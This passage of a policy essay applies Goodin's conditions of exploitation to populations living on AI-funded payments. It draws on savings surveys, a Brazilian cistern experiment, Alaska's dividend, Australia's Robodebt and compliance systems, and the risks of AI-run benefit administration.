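In October 2025 the Federal Reserve asked American adults whether they could cover three months of expenses if they lost their main source of income. According to its chapter *Savings and Investments*, 55 per cent had set aside enough to do so. Another 15 per cent could have managed by borrowing, selling assets or using other savings. The remaining 30 per cent could not have covered three months by any of these means. Only 21 per cent of adults with family incomes below $25,000 had set aside three months' expenses, compared with 75 per cent of those with $100,000 or more. Among adults under thirty, 37 per cent had done so.

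Even these answers may be optimistic. Three months of living would cost many families more than $2,000, but only half of adults said they could immediately cover an expense of $2,000 or more from savings. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people were counting retirement funds, which they would use after months without work but not for a sudden bill. An assessor should therefore ask which assets people are counting, and what they would lose later by spending them now.

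In Britain, the Resolution Foundation (2025), a think tank that studies living standards, found that 64 per cent of people had savings worth less than three months' income, as did 53 per cent of those in the top half of the income range. This is a stricter test than the American one, since most people could live for a while on less than their full income. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Savings and debt* cites a regulator's survey in which 22 per cent of adults in households with less than £15,000 a year had no savings in 2024.

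Figures from poorer countries are lower still. The World Bank (2025) reports that about a third of adults in low- and middle-income countries could cover more than two months of expenses after losing their main income. The World Economic Forum's *Why financial health should be a global priority* (2026), which draws on the same survey programme, reports that 32 per cent of adults buy groceries on credit.

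Providers' own rules can also keep need acute. Some American benefits for disabled people go only to those with few assets, and the Federal Reserve notes that these limits deter saving. Forty per cent of adults with a disability had saved three months' expenses, compared with 60 per cent of other adults. Lower employment probably explains much of the difference, but ending a payment when the recipient's savings pass a set limit also keeps her from saving enough to do without it.

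### Subsistence or a flourishing life

On a narrow reading, the vital interests in Goodin's condition of need are interests in subsistence: food, shelter, warmth and basic medical care. Vrousalis takes a much broader view, on which people need whatever they require to flourish. He says that need in this sense does not imply a threshold of sufficiency or decency, so he accepts that super-rich capitalists can exploit merely rich ones, though the exploitation of workers may still be more urgent.

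The broad reading is right about some cases that the narrow one misses. Vrousalis mentions the common observation that a walking disability is no handicap in a building with ramps and lifts. Suppose a tenant who uses a wheelchair lives on the fourth floor, and her landlord lets her know that the lift will be repaired only if she drops a complaint. She has food and a warm flat, but she will probably drop the complaint because she can't leave the building without the lift.

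The broad reading counts too many things as needs. A violinist may flourish only with a rare instrument that a foundation lends her. If that instrument is a need in the same sense as food, nearly every patron, employer and club meets somebody's needs, and the condition no longer helps a regulator decide where to look first.

The two readings also lead to different conclusions about some AI-supported populations. Suppose the law guarantees everyone a flat and enough to eat, while a company supplies tutoring, transport and the software people use to keep in touch, and may cut off anyone it likes. On the subsistence reading, nobody has an acute need for the company's services, so the arrangement passes Goodin's test. On the flourishing reading, people do have an acute need for them, so the arrangement fails if the other conditions also hold.

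An assessor doesn't have to use the same reading for every purpose. Need is acute on both readings where losing the supply would put subsistence at risk, and these cases should come first. Above that level, what people would put up with to keep the supply is a good guide to need. Parents who have enough to eat may still accept a great deal to keep a child in school. Similarly, the household in the earlier burden calculation had £30,000 of its own and still had a lot to lose. On that basis, the tutoring would count as a need but a film subscription would not.

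### Cisterns and votes in north-east Brazil

Needy people differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to measure how much power need itself gives a provider over them. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by reducing need in randomly chosen households. They worked in the dry north-east of Brazil, where many poor people turn to local politicians for help. The exchange of such help for political support is called clientelism. In 2012, an election year, 21 per cent of the people they surveyed asked a candidate for some private benefit, most often health care or water. Politicians granted about half of all requests and had considerable discretion over which ones to grant.

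The researchers found 1,308 rural households with neither piped drinking water nor a cistern, in 425 clusters of neighbours across 40 municipalities. They assigned 615 of these households, in 189 clusters, to receive a concrete cistern that holds up to 16,000 litres of water collected from the roof or delivered by truck. The other 693 households, the comparison group, got nothing from the experiment. A charity began building the cisterns in January 2012, and local politicians had no say in who received them. By the end of 2012, 67.5 per cent of the households assigned a cistern had one, but so did 20.2 per cent of the comparison group, mainly because the federal government had unexpectedly paid for more cisterns. The researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, so their estimates probably understate the effect of having a cistern.

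Over 2012 and 2013, being assigned a cistern reduced the share of people who asked a politician for a private benefit by 3.0 percentage points, or about a sixth, from 17.7 per cent. The fall was about the same in the election year and the year after. The researchers took talking with a local politician at least monthly before the campaign as a sign of a clientelist relationship. Among people who had done so, the share making requests fell by 10.9 points, from 28.5 per cent. The researchers found no clear effect among everyone else.

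Each Brazilian voter is assigned to a particular electronic voting machine, which made it possible to study voting without breaking the secrecy of the ballot. Within the same polling place, some machines served more people from cistern households than others. Across 909 machines in the 21 municipalities where the mayor was running for re-election, each additional person assigned to the cistern group meant 0.10 fewer votes for the mayor. The chance that such a person voted for the mayor therefore fell by about ten percentage points. Challengers gained about as many votes as mayors lost, and turnout barely changed.

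The voting result is less certain than the result on requests. The estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.058, so the true effect could be much smaller. If cisterns made no difference, the probability of a result this strong would be 0.04 under the researchers' preferred method. When they included municipalities where the mayor's group ran another candidate, the estimate fell to 0.08 and this probability rose to 0.09.

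Ma, Monpetit and Nordstrom reran the analysis in 2023 and reproduced the published results, but argued that the finding about people in clientelist relationships did not hold under a stricter definition of those relationships. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues maintain in *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* that it does. This dispute doesn't affect the finding that requests fell overall.

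The main difficulty for Goodin's test is that a cistern affects two conditions at once, because it makes a household less desperate for a politician's water and also gives it another source. But requests for things a cistern can't supply, such as medicine, fell too, by 2.7 percentage points from 14.6 per cent. The most likely explanation is that households with more secure water had fewer other troubles, or more money to meet them. That supports the claim that need matters in its own right, although some people may have stopped dealing with politicians altogether.

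A fall in requests also does not establish that anybody had been exploited. The researchers measured what people asked for and how they voted, but not whether mayors had imposed unfair terms. They also built only about fourteen cisterns per municipality, in places with an average of 49,000 people. This helped them isolate citizens' behaviour, because politicians had no reason to change their methods for so few households. If everyone had received a cistern, mayors might have made demands in exchange for medicine instead.

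A cistern gives a household a reserve of water but doesn't make it independent. If a family of four used 80 litres a day, a full tank would last 200 days, but the family would still need deliveries in a long drought. In 2012, cistern households in the driest quarter of places received 4,000 litres from trucks, more than twice as much as those in the wettest quarter.

### Work and pay in 2026

Hardly anyone lives mainly on income from AI yet, so whether people who did would be in need depends on what happens to wages. The evidence so far is mixed. The Federal Reserve's fact sheet on its October 2025 survey describes labour market indicators as solid, with some softening. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reported from the same survey that layoffs had risen and that fewer workers had left voluntarily, which usually means workers are less confident of finding another job.

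Young people did worse in some respects. Fifteen per cent of adults under thirty were not working, according to CFO Dive, and many of them said they couldn't find a job. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* also reports that young adults' financial well-being declined while that of adults overall was generally stable. But Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* reports that workers who used generative AI were more likely to expect it to help their careers than to fear that it would replace them. These workers already have jobs, so their optimism is little comfort to someone who can't find a first one. These figures don't establish that AI caused young people's difficulties, because a weaker job market makes it harder to start a career, whatever the cause of the weakness.

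Research on pay and output gives a similar picture. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of policies for an automated economy, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) judge that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding. But they also cite a study of European regions in which the development of AI lowered labour's share of income. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) reads current evidence as suggesting that many uses of AI still help workers rather than replace them. In 2026, then, the need that an AI-funded payment would meet is mostly a possibility that people might prepare for.

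### Pay under full automation

The economic argument for expecting widespread need assumes that AI will eventually do every essential task. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, production combines physical capital, such as machines, robots and computers, with thinking, which can come from people or AI. As long as AI is only a tool, human thinking remains necessary and workers receive a substantial share of income. Once AI can replace people in every essential task, and the supply of AI thinking grows much faster than the supply of human thinking, workers' share of income falls towards zero.

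A smaller share does not always mean lower pay, because total output grows as well. A calculation with their equations and invented numbers makes the difference clear. Write K for physical capital, S for the total supply of thinking and H for human thinking. If output is Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/S), and workers earn what an extra unit of their work adds to output, pay is proportional to

(Y/S)² × (S/H)^(1 − ω).

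ω measures how easily AI can replace a person. The two are perfect substitutes at ω = 1 and imperfect substitutes at ω = 0.5. K and S both start at 1. The table shows the results, as multiples of their starting values, when S grows a hundredfold and H stays the same.

| Growth of physical capital | ω | Output | Pay | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
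| 100 times | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 10 times | 1 | 18 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

In the first row, workers earn ten times as much as before, although their share of income has fallen by nine tenths. They would have reason to complain about inequality, but they would not need a payment to buy food. In the third row, output has risen eighteenfold but pay has fallen by two thirds, and many workers would need such a payment. Pay, and what it will buy, is therefore a better guide than labour's share to whether a population will be in need.

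Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital to become the bottleneck, which makes the lower rows more likely. But in their baseline, capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, as in the upper rows. They also say a shortage of robots might help manual workers for a while. Nayebi is less pessimistic about work because he assumes that a fixed part of it can't be automated. In his model, as machines do the rest more cheaply, the human tasks become relatively scarce and keep their value. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why labour-intensive services grow more expensive as manufacturing becomes more productive.

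### What an AI-supported population would lose

Whether need is acute depends on how far automation has gone. While AI is a tool, most people will have wages, and an AI dividend will supplement them. If AI automates only some occupations, need will be acute mainly among people who worked in them, and a national average would not show this. Under full automation with low pay, need would be acute for almost everyone without substantial capital.

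An AI-supported population, by definition, gets most of its living from the payment. The savings figures are the best available guide to how soon people would be in difficulty without it, and they suggest that about three in ten American adults would be in difficulty within three months. But those figures describe people who mostly have wages to save from. A population with no wages could have larger reserves if the payments were generous and people were free to save them, or smaller ones if people had come to believe, after years of reliable payments, that they didn't need any.

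The loss would also be harder to repair than an ordinary redundancy. Someone who loses a job today can live on three months' savings while looking for another, but those savings would only delay the damage if employers no longer wanted human labour.

Everybody might also lose the payment at once. In the American survey, 23 per cent of adults had received help with an expense from someone outside their household in the previous year. Such help is easier to get when other people aren't short of money too. Bobonis and colleagues point out that neighbours in north-east Brazil can do little for each other in a drought, because the rain fails for all of them. If a government suspended its AI dividend, people's friends and relatives would also be short of money, and anybody selling a car or a flat to raise cash would be competing with thousands of others. A provider that can stop payments one by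 one can't create this general shortage so easily, though it can still ruin any person it chooses.

### Would abundance end need?

Some people will reply that full automation would make almost everything so cheap that people could live on a small private holding of shares or savings. Nobody would then need the payment, so the condition of need would not be met, even without any reform.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for goods that machines can make. Suppose a woman needs £10,000 a year for food, clothes, energy and other goods, and £8,000 for rent. She could live on the income from £450,000 of investments that return 4 per cent a year after inflation. If automation cut the cost of the goods by 90 per cent and her rent stayed the same, she would need only £225,000.

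Her rent may not stay the same. Machines can build more houses but not more land in the places where people want to live. If households keep spending the same fraction of their incomes on a fixed amount of land, its price rises as fast as their total income. If her rent trebled, she would need £25,000 a year and a holding of £625,000, more than before automation. Her food would be almost free, but other people's incomes would have grown faster than hers, and they would outbid her for housing.

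Defenders of the abundance argument could answer that returns on capital might rise too. At 8 per cent, she would need £312,500. She could also move somewhere cheaper, no longer needing to live near a job. These points may be enough for a healthy person without close ties, but they help less if she is looking after a parent in the city or if her doctors are there. Owning a home would protect her from rising rents. Among American adults, 63 per cent own one, but only 19 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 do.

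The argument also assumes everyone already has the small holding. Thirty-eight per cent of American adults could pay an emergency bill of $5,000 or more from savings, so most of the population is far from living on capital. Share ownership is extremely unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for public stock in the United States is above 0.9, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything.

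Somebody would therefore have to provide the holdings, and large AI profits don't automatically give a government the money. Nayebi estimates that to fund a transfer worth 11 per cent of American output, AI would have to become roughly five to seven times as productive as today's automation on the tasks it can do. If the government collected a third of the income from AI instead of about 15 per cent, 3.2 times would be enough. Shared equally, the transfer would give each person 11 per cent of average output per head. That might buy plenty of machine-made goods, but it would buy little housing if house prices had kept up with average incomes.

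Care may also remain expensive. If people still have to provide it, carers' pay will tend to rise with what they could earn in other work that machines can't do, as the Baumol effect predicts. Care for someone who needs help day and night to wash, eat and turn over in bed would then cost several full-time salaries a year. A small private holding wouldn't cover that, however cheap everything else became, and losing the support could kill her within days.

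## Judging how much discretion the provider has

A provider can use someone's need for round-the-clock care to control her only if it can decide whether the carers come. Suppose a public fund pays the carers. An assessor at the fund could decide that she no longer qualifies for night care. The legislature could cut the hourly rate for everybody. The company that runs the fund's payment system could miss a payment to the carers because of a fault, a quarrel with the fund or an instruction from someone with access to the system.

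Each of these is a kind of discretion. Case discretion is the power to decide about one person. Rule discretion is the power to change the terms for everyone or for a whole class of people. Operational discretion is the power of whoever runs the system to stop or delay payments, whether or not they have the authority to do so. One can identify all three by asking the same four questions.

| | Who can change the amount? | On what grounds? | With what notice? | Subject to whose review? |
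|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case discretion | The official or contractor who decides whether this person qualifies | Facts anyone can check, such as age, or judgements, such as whether an excuse is reasonable | The time between the decision and the first missed payment | A tribunal that can restore the payment before the person's savings run out |
| Rule discretion | The legislature, minister or board that sets rates, conditions and budgets | A formula, or any reason that wins a vote | The time between the vote and the lower payment | A court, if some higher law protects the payment |
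| Operational discretion | Staff, contractors and software suppliers who could halt a payment | An instruction from someone with authority, or none | Often none | Someone who would notice the stoppage and could pay by another route |

Case discretion is the easiest to use against a particular person, because the official can make the payment depend on what that person does. A legislature that lowers the rate for a million people can't use the cut to make one of them drop a complaint, but it can attach a condition to everyone's payment or write a rule that affects only a group it dislikes. Operational discretion is usually the quickest to use, and it tends to escape notice because organisation charts show who has authority over a payment but not who could stop it.

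### Officials, rules and mercy

Goodin's claim that welfare rights can remove officials' discretion concerns case discretion. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave reasons to doubt it in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. These workers have more cases than they can handle properly, and their supervisors can't watch them closely. They cope by letting queues grow, choosing whose story to check, and explaining a benefit to one person but not the next. An official with no authority to refuse a pension can therefore still delay it. Lipsky argued that such habits together become the policy that citizens experience.

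Goodin knew of this work, since he cites Lipsky's book in the 1985 article on self-reliance. His claim still holds if rules can leave officials little discretion over individual cases, and whether they can depends on what officials have to establish. A birth certificate settles a person's age. A commenter on *The UBI dystopia*, a LessWrong essay about the dangers of living on state payments, adds that age needs no rechecking, because anyone who is 62 this year will be at least 62 next year. Officials therefore have few decisions to make about an old-age pension.

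Unemployment benefits can involve much more discretion. Australian jobseekers have to search for work, attend appointments, behave appropriately at them and be willing to accept suitable jobs, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official investigation of how the government enforces these duties. Somebody has to judge what counts as appropriate or suitable, and in Australia that person often works for a private employment agency. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a second report from December 2025, recommended closer government oversight of the agencies' decisions. Goodin's claim holds for payments that depend on age or residence, but is much weaker for those that depend on how people behave.

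Richard Titmuss thought it would be a mistake to remove all discretion over individual cases. He was a scholar of social policy and deputy chairman of the Supplementary Benefits Commission, which ran Britain's means-tested benefits. In *Welfare "Rights", Law and Discretion* (1971), he argued against campaigners who wanted precise legal entitlements to everything a claimant might need. He agreed that people should have rights to benefit, but wanted officials to be able to respond to circumstances that no rule-writer had foreseen, such as a family losing its bedding in a flood or a sick child needing the heating on all night. Rules that tried to list every such case would become long and rigid, and claimants would have to fight over which item covered them.

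The earlier calculation of the heaviest burden a household would bear to keep its income helps to show how much of this discretion is safe. Suppose a claimant gets £900 a month by right, and an official may add up to £100. To keep the extra money, she would put up with at most something as bad as losing 10 per cent of her income. If the official controlled the whole £1,000 and she had only £250 to fall back on, she would put up with something up to as bad as losing 75 per cent. Titmuss's proposal is therefore compatible with Goodin's test as long as the part people receive by right covers their vital interests.

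Discretion to excuse people from a rule can be dangerous when the rule is harsh. Suppose the law ends the benefit of anyone who misses an appointment, but officials may excuse people. Once a claimant has missed one, the official who can excuse her has as much power over her as an official who can cut her off at will. An assessor should look at how much the claimant stands to lose if the official decides against her, regardless of whether the decision is legally a penalty or a favour.

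### The Alaska dividend

Even a payment that leaves officials little to decide may be at the mercy of whoever sets the budget. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from the Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund that invests part of the state's oil and mineral revenue. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which forbids anyone to spend the principal. A statute sets out how to calculate the dividend. Its steps appear in the opinion that Justice Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, wrote for the Alaska Supreme Court:

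1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21 per cent of it.
2. Transfer half of that amount to a separate dividend account.
3. Divide the money in the account by the number of eligible residents.

The formula produced very uneven payments. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists $2,069 for 2008, $1,305 for 2009, $878 for 2012 and $2,072 for 2015. A household that lived on this money would have had serious difficulties, but the swings are not evidence of discretion, because a formula tied to investment income will produce them even without interference.

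In May 2016 the legislature voted to transfer an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the transfer to $695.65 million. An override required three quarters of the legislators, who met in July but did not vote to override. Each eligible resident received $1,022. The cut came to about $1,044 per recipient, or nearly $4,200 for a family of four.

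Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the legislature could commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, so that the transfer would happen each year without a vote or the possibility of a veto. They relied on the 1976 amendment, which puts the income into the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted legislators and the governor to weigh every use of public money against the others each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for revenue going into the fund, but the court found no sign that legislators or voters had meant to make another for income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", Winfree wrote.

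Governors had the power to cut the dividend all along, but until 2016 they left the formula's result alone. In 2015, both the statute and more than thirty years of practice would have suggested that nobody had much discretion over the dividend. But the governor could veto the money, since the legislature had appropriated it every year from 1982. The legislature apparently did this because it worried that an automatic transfer would be unconstitutional, a possibility the state's lawyers had raised in 1980 and again in 1983. The governor had also vetoed bonus payments to older residents that a statute required the state to make, and the court upheld that veto in a 2006 case.

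The next table shows what happened to the payment.

| Year | What determined the amount | Dividend per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Formula | $1,884 |
| 2015 | Formula | $2,072 |
| 2016 | Formula, then the governor's veto | $1,022 |
| 2017 | Yearly budget | $1,100 |
| 2018 | Yearly budget | $1,600 |
| 2019 | Yearly budget | $1,606 |
| 2020 | Yearly budget | $992 |
| 2021 | Yearly budget | $1,114 |
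| 2022 | Yearly budget | $3,284 |
| 2023 | Yearly budget | $1,312 |
| 2024 | Yearly budget | $1,702 |
| 2025 | Yearly budget | $1,000 |
| 2026 | Yearly budget | $1,200 |

Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest in the state's history when adjusted for inflation, according to the radio station KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed roughly $3,900. Across 600,000 people, the difference is about $1.7 billion, which shows how much room politicians had to decide the amount. For 2026, the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists $1,200, of which $200 is an energy relief payment. The legislature set the ordinary $1,000 in a bill, according to the news site report *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

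The legislature and the governor can change the amount of Alaska's dividend, and they need no particular grounds. Legislators approved the 2025 figure in May for payment in October, so residents had about five months' notice. The courts will check whether the governor kept within his powers, but they won't decide whether the dividend is too small. By law, he can use a veto to reduce a sum of money but not to strike out words in order to change what the legislature meant it for, so he can't use one to attach a new condition to the dividend.

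The dividend doesn't make Alaskans exploitable, since few people could live on $1,000 a year and a politician can't withhold it from an individual resident. The case matters because an AI-supported population might live on a payment with the same legal structure. Even with a constitutionally protected fund worth billions, residents might not know in April whether they could pay the rent in November.

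Such a payment is also hard to keep universal. *The UBI dystopia* predicts that politicians will find it very difficult to defend payments to criminals, migrants and other unpopular people, so any UBI will acquire exclusions. Alaska's history gives this some support. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid people according to how long they had lived there, but the United States Supreme Court ruled that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Some convictions still disqualify people. In September 2026 the dividend division introduced a form for residents whose convictions courts had overturned, to check whether it owed them money from earlier years. A payment with a few exclusions can still be hard to manipulate, but each exclusion gives somebody something to decide, so it matters how many there are and how vague they are.

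### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated government decisions about individuals, began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover money that the government believed it had overpaid to welfare recipients. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the official inquiry's report, describes how the scheme pursued supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging".

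Averaging treated a person's annual income as if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she seems to have received A$500 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported no income. The government would then demand A$6,500 that she didn't owe.

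*The UBI dystopia* describes how welfare recipients had to prove their innocence under Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example by finding a complete set of payslips from a casual job six years earlier. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about A$4,300 each, according to *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*, in the financial trade publication ifa.

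In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a clause that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also concluded, in a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, that automation was a key factor in the harm because it removed the human element.

Robodebt is a difficult case for the view that welfare rights remove discretion. The recipients had legal entitlements, but for more than four years the government calculated their debts in a way the law did not allow. Goodin's condition concerns a provider's effective freedom, which a legal limit reduces only if someone can enforce it soon enough to help. Unlike the Alaskan statute, which only appeared to bind the governor, Australian law did bind the government, but for years it made little practical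 difference to someone facing a demand for A$6,500.

People at the top chose a method, and software applied it to hundreds of thousands of cases. The harm did not come from the habits that Lipsky described, and no official had to dislike a particular claimant or lose her form. Clerks working by hand might have made more individual mistakes, but many of them would probably have noticed that a woman with no job in March could not have earned A$1,000 a fortnight that month.

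### Payments cancelled unlawfully

In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets its policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, runs much of it. Jobseekers collect demerits when they fail to meet their obligations without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether they can meet their obligations, they enter a "penalty zone". They then lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' payment for a second. After a third, Services Australia cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

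Until April 2022, the law stated that officials "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the circumstances. Official notes on the change gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Titmuss defended this kind of discretion, a power to spare people from a rule that would be too harsh in their case.

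The software stayed the same, so when an official recorded that a jobseeker had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled her payment at once, and nobody considered the rest of her circumstances. By July 2024, when DEWR's head paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their payments this way. After that decision, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the law, and DEWR did not pause those cancellations until September. The pause illustrates why operational discretion should be assessed separately. A person with authority over the rules may order cancellations to stop, but they will continue until someone has found every part of the software that can trigger them.

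According to the ombudsman, this happened because DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Both DEWR and Services Australia maintained that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so they had changed nothing. Parliament had also ordered DEWR's head to issue digital protections covering natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias, but more than three years later the department had only a draft. In June 2025 the consultants Deloitte finished a review of the computer system and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound.

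These cancellations were not exploitation, because nobody gained anything from the 964 people by threatening them, and a payment that ends by mistake gives no one a bargaining advantage. But a claimant who can't tell what will end her payment has reason to avoid anything that might, including complaining about the agency that reports on her. She also has a lot to lose, because the payment for a single adult was already below an estimated poverty line of A$978 a fortnight. The threat extends far beyond these 964 cases. ACOSS (2025), an umbrella body for Australian welfare organisations, counted a million payment suspensions in a year.

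Review was slow. More than two years passed between the change in the law and the pause, while many jobseekers would have been in trouble within weeks. ACOSS also reports that the ombudsman found the government's later attempt to put things right neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) announced compensation for people who had suffered harm and promised to put human decision-makers into the process. They would consider factors such as the risk of homelessness and domestic violence before reducing or cancelling a payment. Reductions and cancellations remained paused.

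### Administration by AI

More capable AI might avoid the mistakes of the Australian systems, which applied fixed instructions. An AI system could read the woman's payslips and see that she had no job in March. It could compare the department's software with an amended statute and point out that "must" had become "may". It could also apply the same rule consistently to thousands of cases a day and give written reasons for each. This would remove much of the discretion that worried Lipsky, which comes largely from staff having too little time for each person.

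AI could also make Titmuss's individual attention affordable. Suppose a government wants to review the circumstances of ten million people every month. If each review takes an official half an hour and officials work 150 hours a month, the government needs more than 33,000 officials. If an AI review costs five pence, all the reviews together cost £500,000 a month. People with unusual needs could get help that no present system has the staff time to provide.

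But the same low cost would help a government, fund or company that wanted to pressure people. At present, treating everyone individually requires thousands of staff, so large schemes mostly use common rules, which give the weakest recipients some protection. In the earlier calculation, three households would accept burdens as bad as losing at most 75, 38 and 17 per cent of their income. A provider that must make the same demand of all three, and wants them all to comply, can ask for no more than the third would accept. If it can set separate terms, it can ask the first household for more than four times as much.

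Terms set separately for each person are also hard to challenge. When everyone is supposed to get the same dividend, a woman who receives less than her neighbour knows that something is wrong. If an AI system sets each payment by weighing two hundred facts about the recipient, the difference alone doesn't show that. To prove that she was penalised for joining a demonstration, for example, she would have to show what she would have been paid if she hadn't joined, and only the provider could run that comparison.

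Some evidence suggests that governments rarely punish people for their views by cutting their benefits. *The UBI dystopia* expected to find people who had lost payments merely for holding extreme political views, but an hour of searching turned up none. It considers the norm against such punishment fairly strong, though weaker when people are punished for attending protests. But this norm developed in systems where punishing dissenters took the cooperation of many officials, any of whom might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If an AI system followed its operator's instructions, far fewer people would need to cooperate. Its designers could train it to refuse unlawful instructions, but then much would depend on who could retrain or replace it.

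AI administration could therefore reduce the case discretion of front-line officials while giving more to whoever sets the system's instructions. A vague standard makes this easier. If the law requires the system to consider "all relevant circumstances", the operator can change thousands of people's payments by adjusting what counts as relevant, without any public change to the rules. A provider has case discretion if it could alter one person's payment without changing a published rule or a fact about that person, even if the process looks impersonal.

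Software suppliers add to the operational discretion. A state that rents its AI system from a company depends on that company to keep it running, and an update may change decisions that nobody in government meant to change. Deloitte found that repeated changes to the Australian system had consequences nobody anticipated, even though programmers could read its instructions line by line.

A human official who approves each decision would help only if she had the time and authority to disagree. With two minutes per case, she would probably approve nearly everything, for the reasons Lipsky gave. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance says the courts have not settled whether a human must exercise every legal discretion, and it advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion.

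An assessor can test such a system by giving it pairs of invented claimants who differ only in something that should not matter, such as whether they have complained. If the claimants who complained do worse across many pairs, the system is penalising complaints. This is easier than testing officials, who would recognise a file they had just seen. But a good result applies only to the version tested, and an operator could install another at any time. The assessor also needs to know who can change the version, and whether anyone outside the provider would find out before the next payment was due.

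## Judging whether the dependent has a real alternative

Even a provider with complete discretion has little hold over people who can get the same thing elsewhere. If the mother's daughter is able and willing to pay her £600 a month, the mother can ignore her son's demands. But the daughter might live in Canada and be able to support her mother only there, after an eleven-month wait for a visa. Or she might work for her brother and lose her job if she defied him. In either case, having a second possible source of money hardly protects the mother from her son.

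An assessor can test the sole-source condition in three steps:

1. List the other sources, including substitutes and anything the dependents could supply for themselves.
2. Price the move to each one in money, delay, lost rights and relocation.
3. Check whether each source is independent of the present provider, or would fail or refuse at the same time.

### The price of moving

Yearly rates can make an alternative look much better than it is. Suppose a woman lives on £18,000 a year from a regional fund, and another region would pay her £14,400. At these rates, she would lose 20 per cent of her income by moving. But the other region pays newcomers nothing for the first four months, and the move would cost her £2,000. In the first year she would have £7,600, 58 per cent less than she gets now. If she has no savings, what her present fund could make her put up with depends largely on that first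 year.

A calculation of moving expenses leaves out some losses. Someone who moves might lose a secure tenancy or her place on a surgical waiting list. If she looks after a parent who can't travel, she can't move, however much money she has. An assessor should therefore judge how hard moving would be for the people least able to do it, because a provider that can treat people individually can pressure them even when most of their neighbours could leave.

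Organisations face similar difficulties when they change AI models, even if they stay with the same company. In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 mini and several other models. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the model OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-5 mini has an input price four times as high and an output price 150 per cent higher. Suppose a benefits office uses GPT-5 mini to summarise claims, with a billion tokens of input and 100 million of output a month. (Tokens are the fragments of words by which AI companies charge.) Its monthly bill would rise from $450 to $1,500. A smaller new model would cost only $150, so money may not be the main obstacle. But if the office had trained its own version of GPT-5 mini on past claims, that version would stop working when GPT-5 mini was shut down. Staff would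 have to build another and check that it treated claimants in the same way, which could easily take more than six months.

### Sources that fail or refuse together

Three funds that share a supplier give people much less security than three unrelated funds. Suppose each fund has a 5 per cent chance of stopping payments in any year. If they stop independently, the chance that all three stop in the same year is 1 in 8,000. If four of those five percentage points come from the possible collapse of their shared supplier, the chance is about 1 in 25.

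Goodin's test applies more directly to sources that refuse together than to sources that fail together, because anyone who can make them all refuse has as much power as a sole provider. Sources may refuse together because they have the same owner, because they have made an agreement, or because they have the same reason to refuse, even if they have never been in contact. For example, twenty landlords who check the same credit file will all turn away the same tenant.

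### Rural wages in India

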